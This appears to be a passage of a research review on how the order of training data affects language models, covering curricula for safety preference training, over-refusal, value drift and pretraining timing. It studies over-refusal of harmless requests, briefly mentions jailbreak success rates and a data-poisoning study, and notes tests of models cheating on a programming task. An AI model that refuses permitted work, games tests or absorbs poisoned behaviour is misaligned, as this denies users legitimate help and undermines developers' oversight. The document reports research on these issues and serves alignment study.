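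Teaching tasks in separate blocks may still encourage separate circuits if something protects the first task. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) simulates people, who can benefit from practising one task at a time. Its network had an extra mechanism that ties units to a context, and more units specialised in a single task after blocked training than after mixed training.

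### Sentences that keep or break rules

The second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of order, because its two main schedules contain the same total share of each kind of sentence. Each sentence is a short profile in an artificial language that gives five facts about a person, such as a name, home city, job or pet. Five rules restrict how these facts can be combined, and one requires anyone named Alice to be a builder. The paper uses "aligned" to mean only that a sentence breaks no rule, and "misaligned" to mean only that it breaks at least one. None of the sentences are harmful, and the misaligned ones are more like wrong labels than a rival goal.

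Four-layer transformers were trained on a mixture of these sentences for 800 passes. On the constant schedule, the share of sentences that broke a rule stayed at 40%. On the shifting schedule, it rose from 5% to 80%, averaging 40%. Both groups were then fine-tuned for 200 passes only on sentences that followed the rules. Each schedule was run 20 times.

After fine-tuning, both groups of networks almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. This is a weak test, because a sentence that triggers no rule counts as aligned. The team therefore also used 250 prompts that stated a rule's condition and stopped just before the word that the rule determines, such as a prompt that names Alice and ends with "works as a". On these prompts, networks from the constant schedule gave noticeably more probability to rule-breaking answers.

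Three further schedules make the role of order clearer:

| Rule-breaking sentences in pretraining | Average share | Rule-breaking on targeted prompts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 5% | Low |
| Rising from 5% to 80% | 40% | About as low |
| 40% throughout | 40% | Higher than with the rising share |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | 40% | As high as with 80% throughout |
| 80% throughout | 80% | High |

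The rising and falling schedules contain the same mixture in opposite orders, and the rising schedule, which put the cleaner sentences first, did much better. Recency can't explain this, because the falling schedule ended with the cleanest data. Training on the falling schedule even led to fewer rule-breaking answers at the end of pretraining, but fine-tuning then helped less. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that later training cannot easily reverse the effects of early training.

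This is some of the clearest evidence so far for path dependence in behaviour. It supports part of the worry, that early examples can matter more than later ones. It does not show that easy cases are a bad start, since the early examples that helped here were those that followed the rules most consistently.

The mechanism probably involves the first attention layer, whose weights settled earlier than those of later layers on both schedules. After the rising schedule, this layer attended more to the word that triggers a rule, such as the name, than it did after the constant schedule, and blocking that attention increased rule-breaking more. Early sentences that mostly followed the rules may have shaped this layer before it settled. The advantage of the rising schedule held with up to 40 rules, with larger sets of sentences and in networks of one to eight layers.

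Other work also suggests that a model can retain what it learned before fine-tuning even when its free text shows no sign of it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, which had accounted for about half of their choices. They could still interpret those rules in a text they were given, and lost this ability only after fine-tuning for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time needed to suppress a rule in the output, but quadruples the time before its internal representation fades. The researchers saw a similar separation in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one. Their result helps explain the gap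 between free text and targeted prompts, but they did not vary the order of pretraining, so it does not explain why one schedule left a smaller gap.

### Spillover in larger models

Over-refusal varies widely between real language models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on harmless questions that look risky and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. A model's refusal rate on these questions barely predicted how often it complied with harmful requests. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 0.80% of the harmless questions and complied unsafely with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A model can therefore be safe without refusing many harmless requests. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

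*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains over-refusal in a way that resembles the copying experiment. Training a model to refuse one request changes its answer to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. In models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes had similar gradients, and ordinary safety training did little to separate them. Refusals of both rose together. Xue and colleagues also found that the spillover depends on similarity. When they paraphrased their harmless rewrites more and more loosely, the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45%.

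Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushed apart the model's internal activity for the two kinds of request. This raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's compliance from 34% to 71% on one benchmark of alarming-looking but harmless questions, with almost no loss of safety. Adding the same 250 harmless lookalikes directly to the safety training raised compliance only to 53%. For Llama-3-8B, the separate stage raised compliance from 59% to 85%, while adding the lookalikes directly made no difference.

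The result fits the idea that refusal training is more selective when the model already separates the two kinds of request. It does not test the effect of order, because the first stage used a different training objective and 500 additional harmful requests.

Real models may not separate tasks as neatly as the copying networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that all six tasks it examined relied on 17 of the same components in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of these were large feed-forward blocks, but circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to each task. Two tasks can therefore use different parts of the same component, and tests that remove whole layers would miss this.

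Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that refusals of harmful requests follow a single direction in a model's internal activity, whatever the task. Refusals of harmless requests, or over-refusals, follow different directions for different tasks and become distinguishable from justified refusals in the early layers. Over-refusal in these models therefore involves more than a single route shared by harmful and harmless requests.

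### Conflicting conventions in a pretrained model

The networks in both experiments were tiny and started from random weights. Harwani and Zheng found that early data have less lasting effect on larger networks, so the effects may shrink with scale. In the closest test on a larger model, *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems written under two incompatible conventions. Chen compared ten orders, keeping the examples and the amount of training fixed.

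How finely the two conventions alternated made little difference when the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. Across eight alternating orders, the share of correct answers that used the second convention varied by only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 points when the learning rate was constant. Teaching one convention completely before the other had a large effect under either schedule. With the falling rate, 87% of the correct answers then used the convention taught last.

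The model solved about the same number of problems whatever the order of the training data. Order mainly changed which of the two correct forms the model used, and here it favored the form in the later data. The learning rate could matter for the artificial language too, because Bruijns and colleagues list a single rate for that pretraining, with no decay.

Chen's problems did not show which convention to use. When Chen marked the convention in the prompt, the effect of order almost disappeared. The copying task is more like this marked version, since its four examples show which rule applies. Yet most of the small networks trained on an even mix never learned to use those examples. A pretrained model may already be good at using such cues, so the order of fine-tuning examples would have less effect. For refusals, the equivalent cue is the harm in the request, so order should matter less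 if the model can already recognise that harm.

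## Preference pairs sorted from easy to hard

A developer can sort the response pairs in preference training so that the model sees clear ones before difficult ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this with safety data in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, and their models gave far fewer harmful responses to unfamiliar requests than models trained on shuffled pairs. Sorting accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest depended on how often the model saw each pair and what the loss compared the model with.

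### The loss and its reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with two copies of a model. Training changes one copy, the policy, and leaves the other, the reference, as it was. For a request x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let

m = log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to a response. The margin m is positive if training has moved the policy towards the preferred response, relative to the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

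−log σ(βm)

where σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. With a small β, the policy has to move further from the reference before the loss becomes small.

Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* that the gradient weights each pair by how wrong the model is. The weight is σ(−βm), where m is how much more the policy favors the preferred response than the reference does, measured in log-probability. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of ½, however easy it is. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.27 when m reaches 10 and to 0.05 when m reaches 30.

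An early shortcut can therefore weaken later training here too. If the first pairs teach the policy to favour anything that sounds like a refusal, later pairs whose preferred response is a refusal will already have a large m and hardly change its parameters. A pair whose preferred response is a helpful answer to the balloon question would have a negative m and a weight above ½.

A developer can also replace the reference with the current policy partway through training. This returns m to 0 and the weight to ½ on every pair, so later pairs get a full signal regardless of what the model has already learned. It also lets the policy drift further from the original model, because the loss measures movement from a new starting point.

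### Curri-DPO and the gap between two responses

*Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first curriculum for DPO, called Curri-DPO. Each request has four responses, rated by GPT-4 or by people. The best response is always the preferred one. It is paired with the worst response in an easy pair, the third best in a medium pair, and the second best in a hard pair. The model trains on the easy pairs, then the medium ones, then the hard ones, and the model from each round becomes the reference model for the next.

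Curri-DPO beat standard DPO by up to 7.5% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer. But Curri-DPO used three pairs per request and standard DPO used one, so this comparison mixes the effects of order and extra data. Pattnaik and colleagues also report that introducing the pairs step by step worked better than pooling them, though the step-by-step method also updates the reference model.

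Some later curricula sort pairs by the complexity of the request as well as the gap between the responses. Curri-DPO trains on each set in turn without returning to earlier ones, but Croitoru and colleagues, who work on image generators, keep the easy pairs in the pool when they add harder ones, which amounts to replay.

A pair with a wide gap in quality can be easy for superficial reasons. For example, if the best response is usually longer than the worst, a model could get most easy pairs right by choosing the longer response. Two later studies found signs of this while testing whether the hardest pairs are useful at all.

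### Whether the hardest pairs help

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, on ten different subsets of the data and recorded when each run began to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order from run to run, as Wu and colleagues also found with images, so training seems to follow a rough curriculum even when the data is shuffled.

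Gao and colleagues then compared training on all pairs in random order, all pairs sorted from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50–60% in random order. They measured each pair's difficulty by a separately trained model's loss on it. The sorted runs did about as well as the runs trained on only the easiest pairs until they reached the difficult pairs, when their performance declined. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the difficult pairs, and little came from the order.

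Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline, so mislabelled pairs were probably not the main problem. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help either, so the decline is unlikely to have come from forgetting the easy pairs. Changing the learning rate also did not help. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. A model with 3 billion weights did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn.

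Dropping the hard pairs does harm if they include the cases where a shortcut fails. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which trains on the easier half of the pairs, tends to favour long responses.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, kept the hard pairs but trained on them differently. They counted a pair as harder when the ratings of its two responses were closer. In their experiments with DPO, sorting all the pairs from easy to hard worked better than shuffling them, but the hardest pairs still did harm. Their explanation is that when two responses are nearly alike, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one. They therefore used DPO on the easy pairs, then trained the model simply to imitate the preferred response in the hardest 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs.

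With Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on one benchmark from 16.8% to 36.7%, or from 9.4% to 14.4% when corrected for length. On another benchmark, it fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Pang and colleagues also tried stopping before the hard pairs. Adding the imitation stage noticeably improved the length-corrected score and only slightly lowered the uncorrected one. They take this as a sign that the last stage counteracts the drift towards long answers. If so, the hard pairs at the end partly corrected a shortcut that the easy pairs had encouraged, though only with a different loss.

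### Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues wanted models to refuse harmful requests even when the requests differed from those in the training data. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that lacked the original safety training, so the models had to learn to refuse from the new preference pairs.

Kumar and colleagues needed pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which were uncommon in two public collections. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which marks the safer of two responses, 82% of the preferred responses were still unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected responses were safe, because the labels often reflected helpfulness. The team used GPT-4o-mini to select 10,931 suitable pairs from 92,840, and trained on about 7,400 of them.

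Their method, Staged-Competence, has three parts. The difficulty score compares the starting model's own answer to a request with the two responses in the pair:

score = cos(own answer, safe response) − cos(own answer, unsafe response)

Here cos is the similarity between two texts after a small language model turns each into a vector. A pair with a high score counts as easy because the model already answers much like the safe response.

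The second part is a schedule, borrowed from machine translation, for letting harder pairs in. Each pair gets a rank d from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). At step t out of T, the model trains on pairs drawn from those with a rank of at most

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²)

When c₀ is 0.01, the pool holds half the pairs after a quarter of the steps and 71% after half the steps, so its growth slows during training.

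The third part comes from Curri-DPO. Kumar and colleagues divide the sorted pairs into three equal buckets and train on one bucket at a time, without returning to earlier ones. They restart the schedule for each bucket. After each bucket, the current model becomes the new reference model.

The comparison covers five training methods with three seeds each. All had the same number of steps, except that Yi trained for four passes per stage instead of five under Staged-Competence. The table gives the share of harmful responses, in percent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests that differ from the training data:

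| Training | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 84.9 |
| Shuffled pairs (standard DPO) | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Square-root schedule, one stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Three stages with new references, shuffled within each (Curri-DPO) | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Three stages with new references and the square-root schedule (Staged-Competence) | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

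Staged-Competence also did best when the researchers tried to trick the models into complying. Attacks succeeded 20.9% of the time, averaged over five kinds, compared with 37.4% for standard DPO, but scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by one to three points. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200. Nearly all of its errors were harmful responses that it judged safe.

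The benefit persisted with about four times as many pairs, taken from a third collection, but its size varied a lot. The rate of harmful responses fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama. Among Qwen models, the gain grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion weights to 29 points at 8 billion. Both tests used single runs.

On held-out pairs from the training collections, all five methods scored within about three points of each other at ranking the safe response above the unsafe one, though the resulting models behaved quite differently on unfamiliar requests.

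### How much of the gain comes from order

Only one comparison changes the order and nothing else. The sorted runs averaged 19.3% and the shuffled runs 23.5%, with the same pairs, number of steps and fixed reference. Sorting alone therefore accounts for about 4 of the 13.6 points that separate Staged-Competence from standard DPO.

For Llama and Yi, this looks like a real order effect. On every set of requests, the gap between sorted and shuffled runs was at least about twice the spread between seeds. For Qwen, the gap was smaller than the spread. On one set, Qwen's results had a standard deviation of 10.3 points under standard DPO but only 2.9 in the sorted runs. The seed sets the order of the examples as well as the initial adapter weights, so some of the variation under standard DPO may itself be an order effect, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of any spread.

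None of the five methods sorts from hard to easy, so the effect of direction remains untested among them. This is a serious gap, because some older curriculum experiments found gains in both directions. A few related experiments do include a hard-first control. *mR3* (2025) describes language models that judge responses in many languages, and compares shuffled, easy-first and hard-first training. Difficulty depended first on how often another model answered correctly, then on length. Easy-first training did best on a validation set.

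*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) tests the effect of order in reinforcement learning. The method trains on a chain of intermediate reward models to adapt to a user whose preferences are hard to optimise for. Results were worse throughout when the same stages, each with the same budget, came in random order. But the stages reward different things, so this is closer to ordering tasks than to ordering examples of one task. A well-chosen chain may also end with a reward model closer to the target than a random order does, in which case recency would explain part of the difference.

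In Kumar's experiment, the square-root schedule made a bigger difference than sorting, but it also changes how often the model sees each pair. If batches are drawn uniformly from the pool, a pair of rank d, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, appears about 10(1 − d) times over five passes. The model sees the easiest pairs about ten times, the middle ones five times and the hardest almost never. With one stage for the whole dataset, the easier half of the pairs makes up three quarters of the training.

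This looks a lot like the selection that Gao and colleagues recommend, and may work for the same reason. Splitting the data into three buckets reduces the imbalance because each third gets an equal number of steps, but the hardest pairs within each third still rarely appear. Kumar and colleagues did not run a control that shows the model each pair as often as the schedule does but in shuffled order, which would help measure how much the order matters here.

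Updating the reference model did little by itself, with the Curri-DPO runs averaging 19.1%, almost the same as plain sorting. When combined with the square-root schedule, it lowered the average from 13.9% to 9.9%. The margin between safe and unsafe responses also jumped at the start of each stage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to the fresh signal from harder pairs, but resetting the reference model would strengthen the signal even if the pairs were no harder.

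The learning rate may also have affected the results. Kumar and colleagues list one rate for all methods but don't give a schedule. If the rate fell during each run, it may have reset to its full value for every bucket in the staged runs, but it could not have reset in the single-stage runs.

### Suppression beyond the opening words

Safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if a harmful response is already under way, it tends to continue much as it would have before the training. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment, where "shallow" refers to how far into a response the training reaches. Even a model that suppresses harmful text throughout a response could still decide which requests to refuse by looking for alarming words.

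To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe responses from their test pairs and went through them token by token. For the token yₜ at position t, the suppression is

δ(t) = log π_before(yₜ) − log π_after(yₜ)

where the two probabilities come from the model before and after training, given the request and the response so far. A positive value means that training has made the next unsafe token less likely.

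Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 after standard DPO, meaning a typical unsafe token had become about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after Staged-Competence, or about 8,000 times less likely. Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper alignment and use it to explain why the models held up better against attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

The suppression is stronger than after standard DPO, but it may not reach deeper into the response. It was about three times as large summed over all positions and 2.7 times as large between positions 20 and 100, so it increased no more at later tokens than across the response as a whole. Renewing the reference twice lets the model move away from its starting point three times, which could increase suppression at every position. Kumar and colleagues ran the test only on standard DPO and Staged-Competence, so it doesn't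 measure how much sorting contributed.

### When the model already gives the safe answer

Kumar and colleagues' difficulty score, like those used in other curricula, does not identify the cases where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. The starting models complied with most harmful requests, so a request full of alarming words could well be rated hard, even though a keyword rule would get it right. The request about the confused relative's will could be rated easy if the model happened to suggest a lawyer.

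The result still counts against a broad version of the worry. If starting with easy pairs taught models a crude rule that harder pairs could not correct, the sorted models should have handled unfamiliar requests worse than the shuffled ones, but they did slightly better. For kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, the full method, Staged-Competence, also cut harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5%. This was about the same proportional reduction as for the common kinds.

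But all of these tests use harmful requests, so a model that refused anything suspicious would do very well on them. A lower rate of harmful responses could mean that the model recognises harm better, or that it has learned this shortcut more thoroughly. Distinguishing the two requires tests with harmless requests that look dangerous.

On XSTest, a standard set of such requests, over-refusal was 0.1% for Llama, 0% for Qwen and 1.6% for Yi after standard DPO, and 0.3%, 0% and 1.1% after Staged-Competence. Neither method seems to have taught the models to refuse requests just because they contain alarming words. But the rates under standard DPO were already so low that a better order could hardly improve them, and Kumar and colleagues give no XSTest figures for the runs that only sorted the pairs. Entrenchment requires a shortcut that forms early, and there is no sign of one in these figures.

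The model could still have learned a broader rule that XSTest did not detect. Xue and colleagues found such a rule by testing a model on harmless rewrites of its training requests, but XSTest's questions are not based on the preference pairs that Kumar and colleagues used. A model could therefore pass XSTest and still refuse harmless requests that resemble its training data.

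## Supervised fine-tuning first, preference training second

If early training entrenches what a model learns, supervised fine-tuning should influence its behaviour more than the preference training that follows. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions models expressed on contested topics through both stages. Fine-tuning largely set these opinions. Ordinary preference training changed them little, but preference pairs that clearly favoured one side could overturn them.

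### Measuring a model's stance

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues selected 550 questions on which people's values differ, 50 for each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

The researchers saved versions of each model during training and had every version answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives three probabilities that add up to 1, which the researchers treat as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Answers that avoid taking a position count as neutral, so a rise in neutrality can mean that the model is declining to answer more often.

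Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of one stance over a stage of training:

drift magnitude = probability at the end − probability at the start

If the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.68, for example, the drift magnitude would be 0.38. Drift time measures how quickly the change happens, as the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. Drift time means little when the stance hardly moves, because the high or low point may then be noise.

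### Results of the two stages

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Each was trained on one of two public datasets, either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions with answers.

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that the change was nearly complete about 9% of the way through training. The team saved a version every 500 steps out of about 6,000, so this point falls at about the first saved version. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. The other models also changed early, and they changed more on WildChat than on Alpaca.

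These shifts match the stances in the data. Of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a side effect.

The team then applied preference training to the fine-tuned models, using about 61,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, another public collection. They compared DPO with two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate model to score answers, then rewards the language model for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from its fine-tuned version. SimPO uses no reference model and trains the language model to make the preferred response more probable per token than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

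Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal. On UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.11 with PPO, 0.02 with DPO and 0.18 with SimPO. "Minimal" doesn't fit some of the other results well, since SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training stages. These versions scored much like the released models on tests of unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating on a programming task. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. A developer who wanted to reduce over-refusal in these two models would have good reason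 to start with the fine-tuning data.

### The value gap in preference pairs

A preference pair can change a model's stance only if its two responses differ in stance. Suppose both responses to a question about immigration are neutral, but the preferred one is clearer. Training on that pair teaches the model to write more clearly but doesn't change its stance.

Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance between the two responses the value gap. In both public collections, this gap was very small for most pairs, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone and style.

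To widen the gap, they had another language model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one condition they marked the supporting response as better, and in the other they marked the opposing response as better. The table shows how much the probability of the favoured stance changed in Llama-3-3B after fine-tuning on WildChat:

| Algorithm | Immigration, support favoured | Immigration, opposition favoured | Average of 11 topics, support favoured | Average of 11 topics, opposition favoured |
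|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

With DPO, preference training clearly overrode the earlier stance. The largest changes were on abortion, where the probability of opposition rose by 0.90 in one condition and the probability of support rose by 0.84 in the other. In the first condition, opposition must therefore have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more. There were exceptions, such as racism, where preference training that favoured support lowered the probability of support by 0.07.

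DPO also changed the model quickly. On immigration, its drift times of 0.45 and 0.56 correspond to about 400 and 500 steps. Training on WildChat had taken about as many steps to make the model neutral, with batches four times as large as DPO's.

According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. That would be a mild form of entrenchment. The results for Llama-3-3B are weak evidence for this, because across the 11 topics the model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. Qwen3-4B fits the description better, moving an average of 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition.

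Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weaker effects of PPO and SimPO to the algorithms themselves. PPO penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model, and a smaller penalty did allow more drift. SimPO's training signal fades once the preferred response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. But both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for fine-tuning. The researchers list only one rate per algorithm, so the lower rates could explain much of the difference. DPO is the fairest test of whether the earlier stance resists change, because its learning rate was closest to that of fine-tuning.

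PPO may also have more effect after a different first stage. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. But it gives identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in this setting, which suggests that at least one set is wrong.

### Weak evidence for entrenchment

The opinions learned in fine-tuning survived preference training on ordinary data, but this is weak evidence of entrenchment because that data contained little information about opinions. When the preference pairs favored one side of an issue, DPO changed the model's stance within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning had likewise quickly changed the stances learned in the earlier pretraining stage.

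Neither Bhatia and colleagues nor the Google DeepMind team reversed the two stages, so their results can't show an order effect. Even a reversal would be hard to interpret, because the stages differ in their data, loss and learning rate. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on WildChat and then Alpaca, and another on Alpaca and then WildChat, with the same number of steps and a constant learning rate. It would be evidence of entrenchment if both copies kept the stance of their first dataset, and of overwriting if they took on the stance of their second.

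The value gap also matters for refusals. Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. Preference pairs that contrast a polite refusal with a blunt one won't correct this, even if the developer includes thousands of them. The pairs have to contrast a refusal with a helpful answer. A shortcut could therefore survive preference training if no pair contrasts it with better behavior, regardless of when the model learned it.

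### Harmlessness and helpfulness in either order

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) varied the order within preference training. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, in both orders. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which training moved the model towards the preferred response, compared with the original model. An untrained model scores 50%.

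The table shows accuracy in percent. HelpSteer2 is a collection of responses rated on several qualities, including verbosity (how detailed they are) and coherence.

| Data | Order | First objective, after its own stage | First objective, at the end | Second objective, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
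| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |

On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the second stage of training partly undid the first. Both HelpSteer2 objectives scored higher when trained last, as one would expect if later training overwrites earlier training. On HH-RLHF, however, training on harmlessness first and helpfulness second gave better results for both objectives, though only by about two points.

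On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training did not erode harmlessness. The harmlessness signal was much stronger there, with an average margin between preferred and rejected responses of 14.1 after the first stage, compared with 0.9 on HH-RLHF. Many HH-RLHF pairs contain little information about safety, as Kumar and colleagues found, which may help explain the difference. As with opinions, what a model retains seems to depend partly on how clear the training signal is.

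Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second objective directly opposed the first. The gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, so direct opposition probably wasn't the main cause of the losses. Order can still matter, because the commutator can be large even when the gradients don't conflict.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both orders in *OrthAlign* by generating answers. Their method restricts the second stage to weight changes that should barely affect what the model learned in the first. They measured harmlessness as the share of harmless answers to harmful requests, and helpfulness as the win rate on ordinary instructions.

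In the OrthAlign experiments, a Llama 3 model started with a harmless rate of 46.7% and a helpful win rate of 50.0%. Ordinary DPO on harmlessness alone raised the harmless rate to 90.4% but lowered the helpful win rate to 35.9%, which could mean the model had become too cautious. Training with OrthAlign on harmlessness and then helpfulness gave 88.1% and 71.1%. So if early safety training makes a model too cautious, later training can correct much of that while keeping most of the safety gain.

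With OrthAlign, the reverse order gave a harmless rate of 92.7% and a helpful win rate of 61.9%. Each objective did better when it came last, by about 5 points for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to training order because the average scores were close, at 79.6 and 77.3. But the trade-off between the two objectives was substantial, and a developer who cared mainly about one would have reason to train for it last.

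The paper's results for ordinary DPO don't show which order is better. Helpful-first training averaged 68.7, but the average for harmless-first training is given as 64.4 in one place and 69.4 in another, for what appears to be the same run.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) repeats the comparison with a different method and reports an average of 86.3 for harmless-first training and 82.1 for helpful-first. Harmless-first training scored slightly higher on average both here and in the OrthAlign result. However, both teams ran their main experiments in that order and tried the reverse only afterwards, so their settings may suit harmless-first training better.

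None of these comparisons tests which rule for refusing the model has learned, because ordinary instructions rarely contain alarming words.

### Position within one fine-tuning run

An example's position can matter even in shuffled data. In *Mitigating Training Imbalance in LLM Fine-Tuning via Selective Parameter Merging*, Ju, Ni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems and, separately, on the Alpaca instructions. They trained for three passes, with a new order in each, then measured the final model's loss on every training example. Examples that appeared early in the first pass had higher losses than those that appeared late. The pattern held when they repeated the experiment with different orders.

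Recency doesn't easily explain this, because the model saw every example two more times, in new positions. The learning rate may be one cause. If it starts low and rises over the first steps, as it often does in fine-tuning, the earliest examples change the model less. Another possible cause is that the model mostly learns the general format of the task from the first batches, and can learn more of the details of each example from later ones.

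Ju and colleagues then combined the weights of several models trained in different orders. In the combined model, the loss no longer depended clearly on an example's position, and accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 41.3% to 45.3%. The gain was about the same when the same examples always shared a batch and only the order of the batches changed, so it did not come from varying which examples were batched together. But combining models can also help by averaging out other random differences between runs, so we can't tell from the gain how much harm the uneven learning had done.

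If the same happened in a curriculum, the model would learn the early, easy cases less thoroughly than the later, hard ones. This wouldn't rule out entrenchment, because loss on a training example measures only how well the model reproduces that particular answer. A model could forget the exact wording of its first refusals and still tend to refuse requests that contain alarming words.

Early examples can also have the stronger effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a model learned from a small number of bad examples at the start of fine-tuning, but not from the same number at the end. With more bad examples, placing them at the end became more effective, and enough clean training afterwards gradually removed the effect of the early ones.

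## Safety text introduced early, midway or late in pretraining

Souly and colleagues varied where bad examples appeared within a single fine-tuning run. In early 2026, two teams published experiments that varied when safety material appeared in pretraining. One team recommends adding it early, while the other got most of the benefit by adding it at the very end. These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because neither team could change the timing without changing something else.

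### Four starting points for one set of safety material

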